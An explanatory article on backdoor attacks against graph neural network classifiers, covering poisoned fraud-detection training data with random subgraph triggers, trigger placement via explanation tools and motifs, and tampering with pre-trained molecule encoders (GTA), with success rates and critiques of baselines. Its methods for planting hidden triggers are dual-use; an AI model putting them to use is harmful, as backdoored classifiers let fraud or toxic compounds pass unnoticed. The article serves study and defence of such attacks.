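# Backdoor attacks on graph neural network classifiers and the risk in models supplied by third parties

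## Graph classifiers, backdoors and the outsiders who can plant them

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data structured as a network, or graph, such as payments between accounts, calls between the functions of an app or bonds between the atoms of a molecule. It usually labels a whole graph or one of its members, for example as fraudulent, malicious or toxic. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker has taught the model. The model labels ordinary inputs as it should, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it returns the label the attacker chose. For graphs, the trigger is usually a small subgraph, which is a few nodes connected in a certain way. Researchers described the problem for image classifiers in 2017 and for GNNs in 2020. It mainly concerns businesses that get the training data, the training itself or the finished model from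 outside.

### From a graph to a label

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a graph of Bitcoin payments, for instance, each node can stand for a transaction and each edge for a flow of currency between two transactions. Each node also has a list of numbers, called its features, which might record the amount of a payment, the type of an atom in a molecule or the number of edges the node has. A computer stores the graph as two matrices. The feature matrix $X$ has one row of features per node. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere.

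The network then works in rounds. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write round $k$ for a node $v$ as two steps:

$$a_v^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}\big(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\big)$$

$N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours, $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector for $v$ after round $k$, and $h_v^{(0)}$ is the node's own row of features. The designs differ mostly in how they aggregate. A graph convolutional network (GCN) averages a node with its neighbours, while a graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds them up, which preserves more information: an average of the neighbours alone cannot tell two identical neighbours from three, and a sum can. In both designs the result also passes through weights that training adjusts. To label a whole graph, a last step pools the node vectors after the final round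 $K$ into one vector, from which a small classifier picks the label:

$$h_G = \text{READOUT}\big(\{h_v^{(K)} : v \in G\}\big)$$

In a chain of four transactions, A–B–C–D, a single feature is 1 for A and 0 for the rest. Each round adds the neighbours' numbers to the node's own, with the learned weights left out to keep the arithmetic short. In the first round, B becomes 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. In the second, C becomes 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, because B now passes on what it received from A. D stays at 0, since it is three steps from A and two rounds carry information only two steps. If someone links A to both C and D, the three form a triangle. A's row in the adjacency matrix changes from 0, 1, 0, 0 to 0, 1, 1, 1, and the two rounds give quite different results.

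| Node | Start | Chain, round 1 | Chain, round 2 | With triangle, round 1 | With triangle, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum (readout) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 14 |

Adding two edges has changed the graph's number from 5 to 14. Training determines which label goes with each region of the vector space, so neither number means "fraudulent" or "legitimate" by itself. Anyone who influences the training can make graphs with the triangle fall in a region they choose.

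Graph classification gives one label to a whole graph, as in the example, while node classification labels each node and skips the readout. The same business problem can take either form. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) split Bitcoin data into 658 small graphs, each containing one transaction and the transactions that exchanged currency with it, and classified every graph as licit or illicit. *Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) kept a Bitcoin network whole and classified its 5,664 nodes, each of which was a transaction.

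A second distinction concerns what the model has seen during training. In transductive learning, the whole graph is present from the start, and the model only has to predict the missing node labels. Inductive learning produces a general rule for nodes or graphs that did not exist at training time. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) presents GraphSAGE, a model built for the inductive case, and tests it on unseen Reddit posts and on entirely unseen protein networks. The two distinctions overlap less than the literature sometimes suggests. Xi and colleagues pair graph classification with inductive learning and node classification with transductive learning, yet GraphSAGE classifies nodes inductively, and the GCN, introduced for transductive use, also works inductively, as *Machine Learning on Graphs* (2020) points out. A fraud service that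 receives new transactions every day needs an inductive model, so it first receives a trigger in a live input. A business with a strictly transductive task has had the entire graph since before training and could in principle search it for triggers.

### What counts as a backdoor

The supply-chain version of the threat comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which studied images. In it, a user gets a neural network from a trainer she does not fully trust, so she holds back some validation data and accepts the model only if its accuracy on that data reaches a threshold $a^*$. A malicious trainer wants the model to pass this check and to give the wrong answers the trainer has chosen whenever the trigger is present.

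Their best-known test used photographs of American traffic signs in three classes. A clean network averaged 90.0% accuracy. A network with a backdoor triggered by a yellow square the size of a sticky note averaged 89.3% on clean images, but it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

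For graphs, Xi and colleagues turn the two goals into a pair of equations. Let $f_{\theta_o}$ be the original network that turns a graph into a vector, $f_\theta$ the attacker's altered version, $h$ the classifier on top, and $m(G; g_t)$ the graph $G$ after the attacker has blended the trigger $g_t$ into it. The attacker wants

$$h \circ f_\theta\big(m(G; g_t)\big) = y_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad h \circ f_\theta(G) = h \circ f_{\theta_o}(G)$$

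where $y_t$ is the target class. With the trigger, every graph should get the attacker's label; without it, the altered model should answer exactly as the original would. Gu and colleagues also count attacks that merely cause some wrong answer when the trigger appears, but most work on graphs assumes a specific target class.

To make an adversarial example, an attacker takes an unaltered classifier and looks for a small change to one input that makes the classifier err, which is why Gu and colleagues liken such inputs to bugs. Zhang and colleagues observe that on graphs, the attacker must optimise a new change for each test graph and has limited success without knowing the target network. With a backdoor, the attacker does the hard work before deployment and can then use one pattern on many inputs. Adaptive triggers reduce this difference somewhat, because the attacker generates a separate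 one for each input. The two attacks still differ in that a backdoor depends on the model having been altered, so the same trigger should have much less effect on a clean model.

Poisoning, which means altering the training data, is the most common way to plant a backdoor. Older poisoning attacks often only made a model perform worse. Gu and colleagues cite an attack on jointly trained models in which changing 10% of the training data caused a 99% misclassification rate for a chosen class. A check on validation data would probably catch that, because the errors occur on ordinary inputs. A backdoored model passes the same check because the validation data contain no triggers.

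### Success rates and their baselines

Two measures follow from the two goals. The clean accuracy drop is the accuracy of a clean model minus that of the backdoored one, both on clean inputs. The attack success rate covers the other side:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{trigger-embedded inputs that the model assigns to the target class}}{\text{all trigger-embedded inputs}}$$

Researchers normally compute the attack success rate over inputs from other classes, since a graph that already belongs to the target class would count as a success even without an attack. (Zhang and colleagues define it this way in words, but their printed formula divides by the number of clean test graphs.) To interpret the rate, one must also know how often a clean model would make the same mistake, as an experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows. They planted a fixed subgraph in 5% of the training graphs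 of three datasets: Bitcoin transactions, real and fake Twitter users, and COLLAB, where the task is to identify a researcher's branch of physics. They then measured how often graphs from other classes received the target label under four conditions.

| Share of other-class graphs given the target label | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, no trigger | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
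| Backdoored model, no trigger | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Clean model, trigger in the input | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Backdoored model, trigger in the input | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The planted association accounts for 27 points of the attack's success on Bitcoin, 23 on COLLAB and 58 on Twitter (the fourth row minus the third), although the three attacks look about equally strong in the bottom row. The backdoor seems to account for most of the success only on Twitter. The clean Bitcoin classifier was so weak that it already passed 40% of illicit transactions as licit. On COLLAB, the trigger sent more than half of the graphs to the target class without any tampering in training. That class had the most training graphs, so the classifier tended to default to it when the trigger disrupted its predictions. A trigger also caused errors without a backdoor in the traffic-sign experiments, where a square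 on the sign lowered the honest network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%.

The clean accuracy drop also needs careful interpretation. On Bitcoin it was 0.03, from 0.73 to 0.70, but the test set held 220 graphs, so the drop amounts to six or seven of them, roughly the sampling error for a set of that size. Researchers can compute the drop because they train a clean version of every backdoored model, but a business that receives one model has no clean version to compare it with. It can only check the model's accuracy against a threshold such as $a^*$, which Gu and colleagues suggest it might take from experience, from a simpler model built in-house or from its contract with the supplier.

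### Why businesses go outside, and who is involved

The usual reasons for using a third party's model are data and computing. Xi and colleagues note that firms reuse pre-trained GNNs where labelled graphs are scarce or training is expensive. One publicly available network they attacked had been trained on 456,000 molecules and 1,310 kinds of biochemical assay, while one of the tasks they adapted it to had 2,000 molecules. A firm with so little data uses the large network as a pre-trained encoder, which turns each graph into a vector, and trains a small downstream classifier on top with its few labels. Sheng, Chen and colleagues, in *Backdoor Attack of Graph Neural Networks Based on Subgraph Trigger*, also cite the amount of data and the cost of computation. Computing for image models was already expensive in 2017. Gu and colleagues report that shortly before a large conference deadline that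 year, the hourly price of a 16-GPU machine at Amazon rose to its ceiling of 144 dollars. Lack of expertise is probably another reason, especially for a payments or medicines company, although these papers cite data and cost.

The arrangement in *BadNets* had two parties, but a deployed graph classifier usually involves three: a supplier that provides data, training or a model; a business that deploys the model; and a customer who submits a graph to be labelled, which may represent a payment, an app or a user profile. *Defense-as-a-Service* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes such an arrangement, in which business owners serve the public with a third party's model and malicious users send it inputs containing triggers.

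A backdoor is useful only if attackers can influence the model while it is being built and submit inputs to it once it is in use. In the simplest case, one fraudster does both, by contributing a few doctored graphs to a crowdsourced training set and later submitting a payment of their own that contains the same trigger. But a supplier with no payments to submit could still profit by selling the trigger to people who have them, and a customer could bribe one of the supplier's employees to plant a backdoor. This is an inference from the incentives; the experimental papers mostly assume one adversary who controls both steps and don't explain how the adversary gained that control. The possibility of such collusion matters to a business because confirming that a supplier has no stake in any particular decision would not rule out a backdoor.

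### The routes in

Outsiders can gain influence over a graph classifier in at least six ways, and these leave the business with very different amounts to inspect.

| Route | What the outsider controls | What the deploying business can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied training data | Some training graphs, and often their labels | The whole dataset, the training run and the finished model |
| Outsourced training | The training procedure and the parameters that come back | The parameters, and the accuracy on data it kept back |
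| Downloaded pre-trained encoder | The encoder's parameters | Those parameters, its own labelled data and its own classifier, but seldom the pre-training data |
| Supplied prompt | A small learned addition that adapts a fixed model to a new task | The prompt and its effect on outputs, but seldom the data behind it |
| Hosted model | Everything up to and including the running server | The inputs it sends and the answers it receives |
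| Joint training with partners | One partner's data and the updates that partner sends | Its own data and the shared model; the separate updates only if it collects them itself |

Poisoning the training data requires the least of an attacker. Malicious users can do it through crowdsourcing, as in Zhang and colleagues' example, by submitting poisoned graphs. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes a node-level attack in which the attacker has the training data but does not know what kind of GNN the victim will train on it. A business can also do the most to protect itself against this kind of attack because it holds the poisoned data, though it would have to find the doctored graphs among the clean ones.

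A hired trainer has far more freedom. Gu and colleagues let the trainer add training samples, change the learning settings or even set the parameters by hand. Only the architecture is off limits, because the user has specified it, so the backdoor has to fit into the ordinary weights. Xi and colleagues describe an attacker who tampers with an encoder and likewise leaves the architecture unchanged, because anyone who compared the model with its published specification would notice an extra part. This attacker does not know which classifier the business will add to the encoder, and often works with a sample equal to only about 1% of the data for the business's task.

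A backdoor in a downloaded model can survive the business's own retraining, though it was much weaker afterwards in a test by Gu and colleagues. They retrained the last layers of a backdoored American traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs. The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish images and 61.6% when the trigger was present, while one retrained from a network without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. Attackers could strengthen the backdoor in advance by multiplying the weights into the neurons that respond to the trigger. A factor of 20 lowered accuracy to 45.1% on triggered images and 68.3% on clean ones.

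Integrity checks on downloads offer limited protection. In 2017 Gu and colleagues looked through the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular collection of pre-trained image models, and found 22 entries without a hash, the digital fingerprint that lets a user verify a file. One well-used model had a hash that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on the model mentioned the mismatch. The researchers suspected an innocent update. Even a matching hash would prove only that the file is the one its uploader specified, and an uploader can publish a correct hash for a backdoored file.

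Prompts are the newest of these products. A prompt here is a small set of learned values, sometimes a small graph, that a user attaches to an input so that a large fixed model can handle a task it was not trained for. In joint training, often federated learning, partners keep their data local and exchange only updates to a common model, but one dishonest partner can send poisoned updates.

Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, classify attackers and defenders by their access to the model: white-box (full access), grey-box (partial access) or black-box (only inputs and outputs). Attackers and defenders may have different levels of access. With a hosted model, the supplier may know everything about the network while the business, which is responsible for the decisions, has only black-box access.

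These routes may be hard for an attacker to use in practice. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) says that current attacks often require access to training data and labels, which a customer would not normally have. *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025) adds that backdoors planted by existing attacks are hard to trigger under real-world conditions, even when an attacker has put great effort into planting them.

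## A fixed subgraph planted in fraud-detection training data

One of the two earliest backdoor attacks on GNNs relied on poisoned training data alone. Zhang and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2020 and published it in 2021. They assume the attacker contributes some of the graphs that a business will use to train its model, but does not know the model's architecture or parameters. Two of their three datasets stand in for fraud-detection services. The attacker wants illicit Bitcoin transactions to pass as licit, or fake Twitter users to pass as genuine. Each Twitter graph contains one user, the accounts that user follows or is followed by, and the follow links among all of them.

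### Four parameters

The trigger size $t$ is the number of nodes in the trigger. The trigger density $\rho$ is the share of its node pairs that an edge joins. For a trigger with $e$ edges,

$$\rho = \frac{2e}{t(t-1)}$$

The trigger synthesis method generates a subgraph of that size and density, and the poisoning intensity $\gamma$ is the share of training graphs that the attacker alters.

Zhang and colleagues draw the trigger at random because a defender could search the data for the simplest trigger, a complete subgraph, which has an edge between every pair of nodes. Their default method, the Erdős–Rényi model, joins each pair of nodes independently with probability $\rho$. They also tried two methods that produce more natural-looking networks. The small-world model arranges the nodes in a ring, links each to its nearest neighbours and then moves most of the edges at random. The preferential-attachment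 model adds nodes one at a time and favours links to nodes that already have many. This last method cannot produce very dense triggers (for 13 nodes the limit is about 0.54), so the researchers compared all three at a density of 0.4. Erdős–Rényi triggers had the highest success rates. The researchers suspect that the other two kinds look too much like ordinary parts of the graphs for a classifier to single them out.

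By default, the trigger has 20% as many nodes as the dataset's average graph, rounded up, with a density of 0.8, and the attacker poisons 5% of the training graphs. The dataset sizes then give these figures:

| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average nodes per graph | 11.5 | 63.1 | 73.5 |
| Nodes in the trigger | 3 | 13 | 15 |
| Node pairs in the trigger | 3 | 78 | 105 |
| Expected edges in the trigger | 2.4 | 62.4 | 84 |
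| Training graphs | 438 | 987 | 3,321 |
| Poisoned graphs | 22 | 49 | 166 |
| Labels that change (expected) | 11 | 24 | 87 |

### From the doctored graphs to the live input

For the Twitter dataset, the attacker generates one 13-node subgraph and uses it as the trigger throughout the attack. The attacker picks 49 training graphs at random, chooses 13 random nodes in each, matches them at random to the trigger's nodes, and replaces the edges among them with the trigger's. Edges from these nodes to the rest of the graph stay the same. In an average Twitter graph, 52.3% of node pairs have an edge, so 13 random nodes already share about 41 edges. The replacement adds about 30 edges and removes about 8, which changes 38 of the graph's roughly 1,960 node pairs, or 2%. The only node feature in these experiments is degree (the node's number of edges), so the features of the 13 nodes change too. If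 a graph has fewer nodes than the trigger, the trigger replaces the whole graph.

The attacker then labels all 49 graphs "genuine". The attacker drew them without regard to their original labels, so about half were already labeled "genuine", and only about 24 of the 987 training labels end up wrong. A business that rechecked 100 randomly chosen labels would expect to find two or three errors, and could easily take them for ordinary mistakes.

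The attacker does not need to interfere with training. The business trains the model as usual, adjusting the weights batch by batch to reduce the error over all the labels. The poisoned graphs come from both classes and have little in common except the trigger, so the model can lower its error by associating the trigger with "genuine". After deployment, the attacker inserts the same subgraph into a fake account's network and submits that network for classification.

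A GIN trained this way classified 82% of the fake accounts containing the trigger as genuine, while its accuracy on clean graphs fell from 0.71 to 0.69. SAGPool and HGP-SL, two GNNs with more elaborate pooling, did the same for 81% and 84%, so the attacker did not need to know which architecture the business would choose. The success rate rose with trigger size, trigger density and poisoning intensity, reaching 90% with a trigger that had 30% as many nodes as the average Twitter graph.

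### The Bitcoin result in counts

The attack had similar success rates on Bitcoin (0.78) and Twitter (0.82), but the clean Bitcoin classifier already made the same mistakes far more often than the clean Twitter one. Of the 245 fake accounts in the Twitter test set, a clean model let about 47 through, and a backdoored model shown the trigger let through about 201. Of the 110 illicit transactions in the Bitcoin test set, the clean model let through about 44 and the backdoored model about 86. Roughly half of the Bitcoin successes could therefore have been expected without any attack, and adding the trigger without changing the training data would have raised the 44 to about 56.

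The Bitcoin trigger is also too small to be distinctive. A random three-node subgraph at density 0.8 is a triangle about half the time and usually a simple path otherwise. In a Bitcoin graph, the central transaction has an edge to every other node, so any further edge closes a triangle. The average size and density imply about 21 edges per graph, of which 10 or 11 lead to the centre, so a typical graph would contain about ten triangles before poisoning. This rough calculation from averages suggests that the trigger conflicts with the design principle of Zhang and colleagues, who want a trigger that is unique among the clean graphs. It is unclear exactly what the Bitcoin model learned from 22 poisoned graphs.

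### What the model had learned to recognise

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues on Twitter data suggests that a backdoored model does not need to memorise the exact subgraph. They drew a new random trigger for every poisoned training graph and every test graph, keeping only the size and density constant. The attack succeeded 81% of the time, against 82% with one fixed trigger. They suggest that the random triggers resemble each other and may even be isomorphic, meaning identical apart from the names of their nodes.

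Identical triggers can't be the explanation at this size. For any one way of matching up the nodes of two such triggers, each of the 78 pairs agrees with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Even after multiplying by all $13!$ possible matchings, the chance that two draws have the same shape is at most

$$13! \times 0.68^{78} \approx 0.0005$$

So the model must have learned something that differently shaped triggers share, probably that they are denser than the graph around them. Each node in a trigger links to an average of 9.6 of the other 12, whereas each node in a random set of 13 from a Twitter graph links to about 6.3 of the other 12.

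Other results fit this reading. The researchers deleted edges from the Twitter graphs to bring their average density to between 0.1 and 0.5, and used a trigger of density 0.3. Success tended to fall as the graphs became denser. It also dipped when the graphs and trigger had the same density, presumably because the trigger no longer stood out. When the attacker put the trigger on the most densely connected 13 nodes of each Twitter graph instead of random ones, success fell from 0.82 to 0.28. Those nodes already had most of the possible edges among them, so a trigger of density 0.8 would have changed little or even left them with fewer edges.

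However, density cannot fully explain the results. Placing the trigger on the nodes with the fewest edges should produce the sharpest contrast, but its success rate on Twitter was only 0.55, compared with 0.68 for the nodes with the most edges. On Bitcoin and COLLAB, placement hardly mattered, with every strategy between 0.74 and 0.83.

Because the model responds to a family of triggers, it is harder for a defender to stop the attack by finding one suspicious pattern and deleting it. Zhang and colleagues searched for dense subgraphs with a tool that was given the exact size of the trigger. It found the trigger in only 13% of the altered graphs on Bitcoin, 5% on Twitter and 2% on COLLAB, presumably because it usually picked out a naturally dense group instead. Deleting the edges of whatever it found harmed the classifier more than the attack. Accuracy on clean graphs fell to 0.53, 0.58 and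 0.59 respectively, while attack success stayed at 0.71, 0.77 and 0.74. Bitcoin has two equally large classes, so an accuracy of 0.53 is little better than guessing. They also proposed a defence with a proof, which classifies a graph by a vote over random samples of its node pairs.

### Choosing the position with an explanation tool

If placement can decide whether an attack works, an attacker may want to choose it deliberately. In *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Xue and Picek (2021) did so with GNNExplainer, a tool that finds the small part of a graph that most influenced a trained GNN's prediction. They ranked the nodes of each graph by importance and put the trigger on random nodes, the most important ones or the least important ones. They kept the density of 0.8 and the poisoning intensity of 5%, and used triggers 20% of the average graph size.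 They tested the attack on two datasets. Mutagenicity contains 4,337 molecules, classified by whether they cause mutations. The other, facebook_ct1, contains 995 graphs of Facebook activity, classified by whether something has spread through the network.

| Attack success rate (%) | Random nodes | Most important nodes | Least important nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, Mutagenicity | 98.2 | 93.7 | 97.7 |
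| GIN, facebook_ct1 | 100 | 95.4 | 100 |
| GraphSAGE, Mutagenicity | 79.7 | 73.6 | 82.2 |
| GraphSAGE, facebook_ct1 | 64.2 | 67.2 | 69.6 |

The most important nodes were the worst place for the trigger in three of the four cases. Xu and colleagues suggest that a trigger there destroys the structure the model uses to tell the ordinary classes apart, so the model needs more of its capacity for those classes and has less left for the trigger. The least important nodes worked about as well as random ones on GIN and somewhat better on GraphSAGE. On facebook_ct1 with GIN, using them also reduced clean accuracy less, by 0.5 points instead of 3.9, a difference of roughly eleven graphs in a test set of about 330.

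The researchers see concealment as the main advantage of using unimportant nodes, because they expect a defender to notice changes in the parts of a graph that drive a prediction. They did not test this against a detector, and it may not hold, because the trigger itself drives the prediction in a backdoored model. A defender who ran GNNExplainer on that model might well find the trigger highlighted wherever the attacker had put it. The method also requires more of the attacker than the original attack does, since the attacker needs a trained model to run GNNExplainer on.

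The high rates on GIN do not show an improvement over the 82% for Twitter, because a trigger of density 0.8 stands out far more in an average Mutagenicity molecule, where an edge joins only about 7% of node pairs, than it does among Twitter users. Xu and colleagues also do not report how a clean model classifies graphs containing the trigger, so it is unknown how much of the success comes from the backdoor itself. In *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack*, Xu and Abad (2023) again compared placing triggers in important and unimportant regions, and noted that most attacks on graphs still placed them at random.

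### Triggers from the network's own building blocks

An attacker can choose a subgraph based on what the data contain rather than drawing one at random. In *Motif-Backdoor*, Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2022) used motifs, small subgraphs that recur throughout a network. They counted how often each of the eight connected patterns of three or four nodes, such as the path, the star and the triangle, appeared in four datasets. A sample of 5% of the graphs gave nearly the same counts as the full data, so an attacker would not need to see much of the data.

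Motifs that were rare or absent in a dataset tended to make the best triggers. The molecules in NCI1, a dataset of compounds screened against cancer cells, contained no closed loops of three or four atoms, and all five motifs with such a loop worked better there than the three without one. This supports the intuition of Zhang's team about unique triggers and gives the attacker a quick way to find one.

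On DBLP_v1, a dataset of computer-science publications, Zheng and colleagues also found that their most successful motif on a GCN, with a 67% success rate, appeared on average 33 times in graphs of the target class and 9 times in the others. They recommend such motifs as triggers. But a pattern typical of the target class should push even a clean model towards that class, so without testing the trigger on a clean model, it is impossible to tell how much of the 67% came from poisoning.

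The full method also chooses the position. The attacker queries the target model for its confidence scores and trains a substitute, called a shadow model, to imitate it. The attacker then takes the nodes with the most edges, removes each in turn, and places the trigger on those whose removal changes the shadow model's output most. Zheng and colleagues compared this with earlier attacks under common limits: triggers of at most four nodes, and poisoning of 10% of the training graphs. On a GCN, they measured these success rates:

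| Attack success rate (%) | Random subgraph, random position | Random subgraph, most important nodes | Adaptive trigger | Motif, random position | Motif, chosen position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 51.5 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 |
| AIDS | 49.4 | 55.6 | 93.2 | 92.7 | 96.9 |
| NCI1 | 76.2 | 78.9 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 98.3 |
| DBLP_v1 | 14.3 | 15.5 | 38.0 | 31.6 | 64.6 |

The first column is the attack of Zhang and colleagues, which does poorly under these limits. Its 14.3% on DBLP_v1 is below the clean GCN's overall error rate of about 20%, so there is no sign that a backdoor formed. On the two molecule datasets, AIDS and NCI1, most of the gain comes from the choice of motif, and position adds little. On PROTEINS and DBLP_v1, both motif and position matter. The second column is for triggers placed at the most important nodes. This placement usually did worst for Xu and colleagues,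 but here it beats random placement on all four datasets. The best position evidently depends on the data and the model, and a general rule such as "hide the trigger where it matters least" does not hold across these experiments.

Zheng and colleagues also trained models on one motif and tested them with another. In the AIDS data, a model trained on a triangle responded to the triangle 84.1% of the time and to a four-node loop 84.6% of the time. On PROTEINS, a model trained on one four-node motif responded to it in 63.3% of cases and to the complete four-node subgraph in 71.8%. The near-equal success of random and fixed triggers on Twitter also suggests that a trigger need not match an exact pattern. A partly damaged trigger may therefore still work. When the researchers removed the 10% of links between the least similar nodes from each input, the attack's success fell by only 4.17% on average.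 They attribute this to the damaged trigger still resembling the original.

The attacker has to query the target model many times to build the shadow model, and the researchers concede that this makes detection more likely. An attacker who only contributes data before the business has trained a model could use the motif counts but would have nothing to query.

### Later attacks and the original as a baseline

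The survey by Yang and colleagues lists the 2020 attack as a seminal work and sorts its successors by what they added. A 2021 paper chose where to place the trigger by centrality, a measure of how well connected a node is. Attacks on federated training followed in 2022, and clean-label attacks, which leave the training labels correct, followed in 2023. Other work replaced the fixed subgraph with adaptive triggers.

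*BadImplant* (Khan, Miah and Bi, 2026) generates its triggers with the Erdős–Rényi model, as the original attack did, and for small graphs with node features it starts from the same defaults of 20%, 0.8 and 5%. But it leaves the original graph intact by attaching the trigger as new nodes, by default with a single edge, instead of overwriting connections among existing nodes. It also plants three triggers at once, each with its own target class.

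For comparison, they also planted three triggers by replacement. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits converted to graphs, the replacement triggers succeeded 2.5%, 21.9% and 78.1% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 90.6% to 18.1%. With attached triggers, all three rates exceeded 99% and accuracy stayed at 90.5%. Replacement also did much worse than attachment on three of the other four datasets, but on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in graph form, it reached 99% or more for every trigger. Because this experiment tested several coexisting backdoors, which Zhang's team never attempted, it does not show that replacement fails with one trigger. The fall in accuracy on MNIST suggests that training broke down there.

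In *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested their version of the original attack on three datasets and three architectures, and it succeeded in 94% to 100% of cases when there was no defence. They criticise that attack for using one fixed pattern on every graph, which they consider easy to detect, and propose one that alters node features and leaves all edges unchanged. The new attack succeeded about as often without a defence. It did better only under a defence that randomly discards part of each graph and takes a vote, which reduced the original attack's success rate to between 61% and 78%.

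These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Zheng and colleagues. On AIDS with a GCN and the same target class, Dong and colleagues report a 98% success rate for the original attack, while Zheng's team reports 49%. The four-node limit in the earlier comparison hardly explains the gap, since an average AIDS molecule has fewer than 16 nodes and a trigger of 20% would have about four. The amount of poisoning doesn't explain it either, because the attacker in Dong's study had access to only 1% of the data, while the one in Zheng's poisoned 10% of the training graphs.

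## A pre-trained molecule model altered before release

A business that downloads a pre-trained encoder seldom receives the training data, so it usually can't check that data for doctored graphs. In *Graph Backdoor*, Xi and colleagues studied attacks through pre-trained encoders and called their method Graph Trojaning Attack (GTA). The supplier alters the encoder's weights before releasing it and uses adaptive triggers, which are tailored to each molecule.

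The paper and the one by Zhang and colleagues both first appeared in June 2020, and each team claims the first backdoor attack on GNNs. Both papers appeared at conferences in 2021, and Yang and colleagues list both as seminal. Which came first hardly matters, because the attacks have little in common. Zhang's attacker alters data that the business then uses for training, whereas in Xi's attack the supplier does the training. Xi's team believed GTA was the first attack of its kind and tested it mainly against simplified versions of itself, so their main results do not show how it compares with Zhang's.

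### What the supplier has to know

The supplier keeps the published architecture and changes only the encoder's weights, using a small labelled sample from the dataset for the business's task, 1% by default. The supplier doesn't know which classifier the business will add or how the business will fine-tune the system (continue training it on its own labelled data). The business may train the encoder and classifier together, called full tuning, or train only the classifier and leave the encoder unchanged, called partial tuning.

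One per cent amounts to only 20 molecules from AIDS, a dataset of 2,000 compounds, and 103 from Toxicant, which has 10,315. Xi and colleagues suggest that an attacker without real data could often synthesise some, citing earlier work on other kinds of neural network. Knowing the task is probably the harder requirement, because a supplier who publishes a general-purpose encoder would have to guess what its users will do with it, or prepare the backdoor for one popular task or one particular customer.

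### Matching embeddings instead of labels

The two goals of a backdoor concern final predictions, which the supplier cannot compute without the business's classifier. GTA therefore works with embeddings, the vectors that the encoder produces for whole graphs. Let $D$ be the supplier's sample, $D_{y_t}$ the graphs in it that belong to the target class, and $D_{\setminus y_t}$ the rest. The attack loss is the average distance between graphs from other classes with the trigger inserted and real members of the target class:

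$$\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta, g_t) = \mathbb{E}_{G \in D_{\setminus y_t},\; G' \in D_{y_t}} \big\| f_\theta(m(G; g_t)) - f_\theta(G') \big\|_2$$

The retention loss is the average distance between the altered encoder's embedding of a clean graph and the original encoder's embedding of the same graph:

$$\ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta, g_t) = \mathbb{E}_{G \in D} \big\| f_\theta(G) - f_{\theta_o}(G) \big\|_2$$

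Suppose an encoder produced two numbers per molecule, with active compounds clustered around (4, 0) and inactive ones around (0, 3). An inactive compound with the trigger inserted might start at (1, 2), which is 3.6 units from the centre of the active cluster. The supplier adjusts the trigger and the encoder until the compound lands at, say, (3.9, 0.1), which is 0.14 units from the centre. Without the trigger, the same compound should stay near (0, 3). Almost any classifier the business chooses will then label the altered compound as active if it labels the real compounds around (4, 0) as active.

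Matching labels would give the supplier less assurance. The supplier would have to train against a substitute classifier and could stop once that classifier returned the target label. The compound might then end up at (2.2, 1.4), just on the active side of the halfway line between the clusters. If a business's classifier had its boundary slightly closer to the active cluster, it would label the compound inactive and the attack would fail.

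### Training the encoder and the trigger in turn

The best trigger depends on the encoder's weights, and the encoder has to learn whatever trigger the supplier is using. Xi and colleagues write this as a bi-level optimisation, in which one minimisation sits inside another:

$$g_t^* = \arg\min_{g_t} \ell_{\text{atk}}\big(\theta^*(g_t), g_t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(g_t) = \arg\min_{\theta} \ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta, g_t)$$

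To solve it exactly, the supplier would have to retrain the encoder after every small change to the trigger. GTA alternates instead. The supplier holds the trigger fixed and takes one or more gradient steps on the encoder. It then takes a step on the trigger, but measures the attack loss at the weights the encoder would reach after one further step of size $\xi$:

$$\nabla_{g_t} \ell_{\text{atk}}\big(\theta^*(g_t), g_t\big) \approx \nabla_{g_t} \ell_{\text{atk}}\big(\theta - \xi \nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta, g_t),\; g_t\big)$$

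This look-ahead approximates full retraining with less computation. In practice, the researchers looked several steps ahead because this made the process converge faster. The approximation still becomes less accurate over time, so about every 20 rounds the supplier trains the encoder thoroughly with the current trigger and continues from there.

Raising the number of encoder steps per trigger step from 1 to 8 reduced the accuracy drop but also lowered the attack success rate. The adaptive trigger was the least sensitive to this setting.

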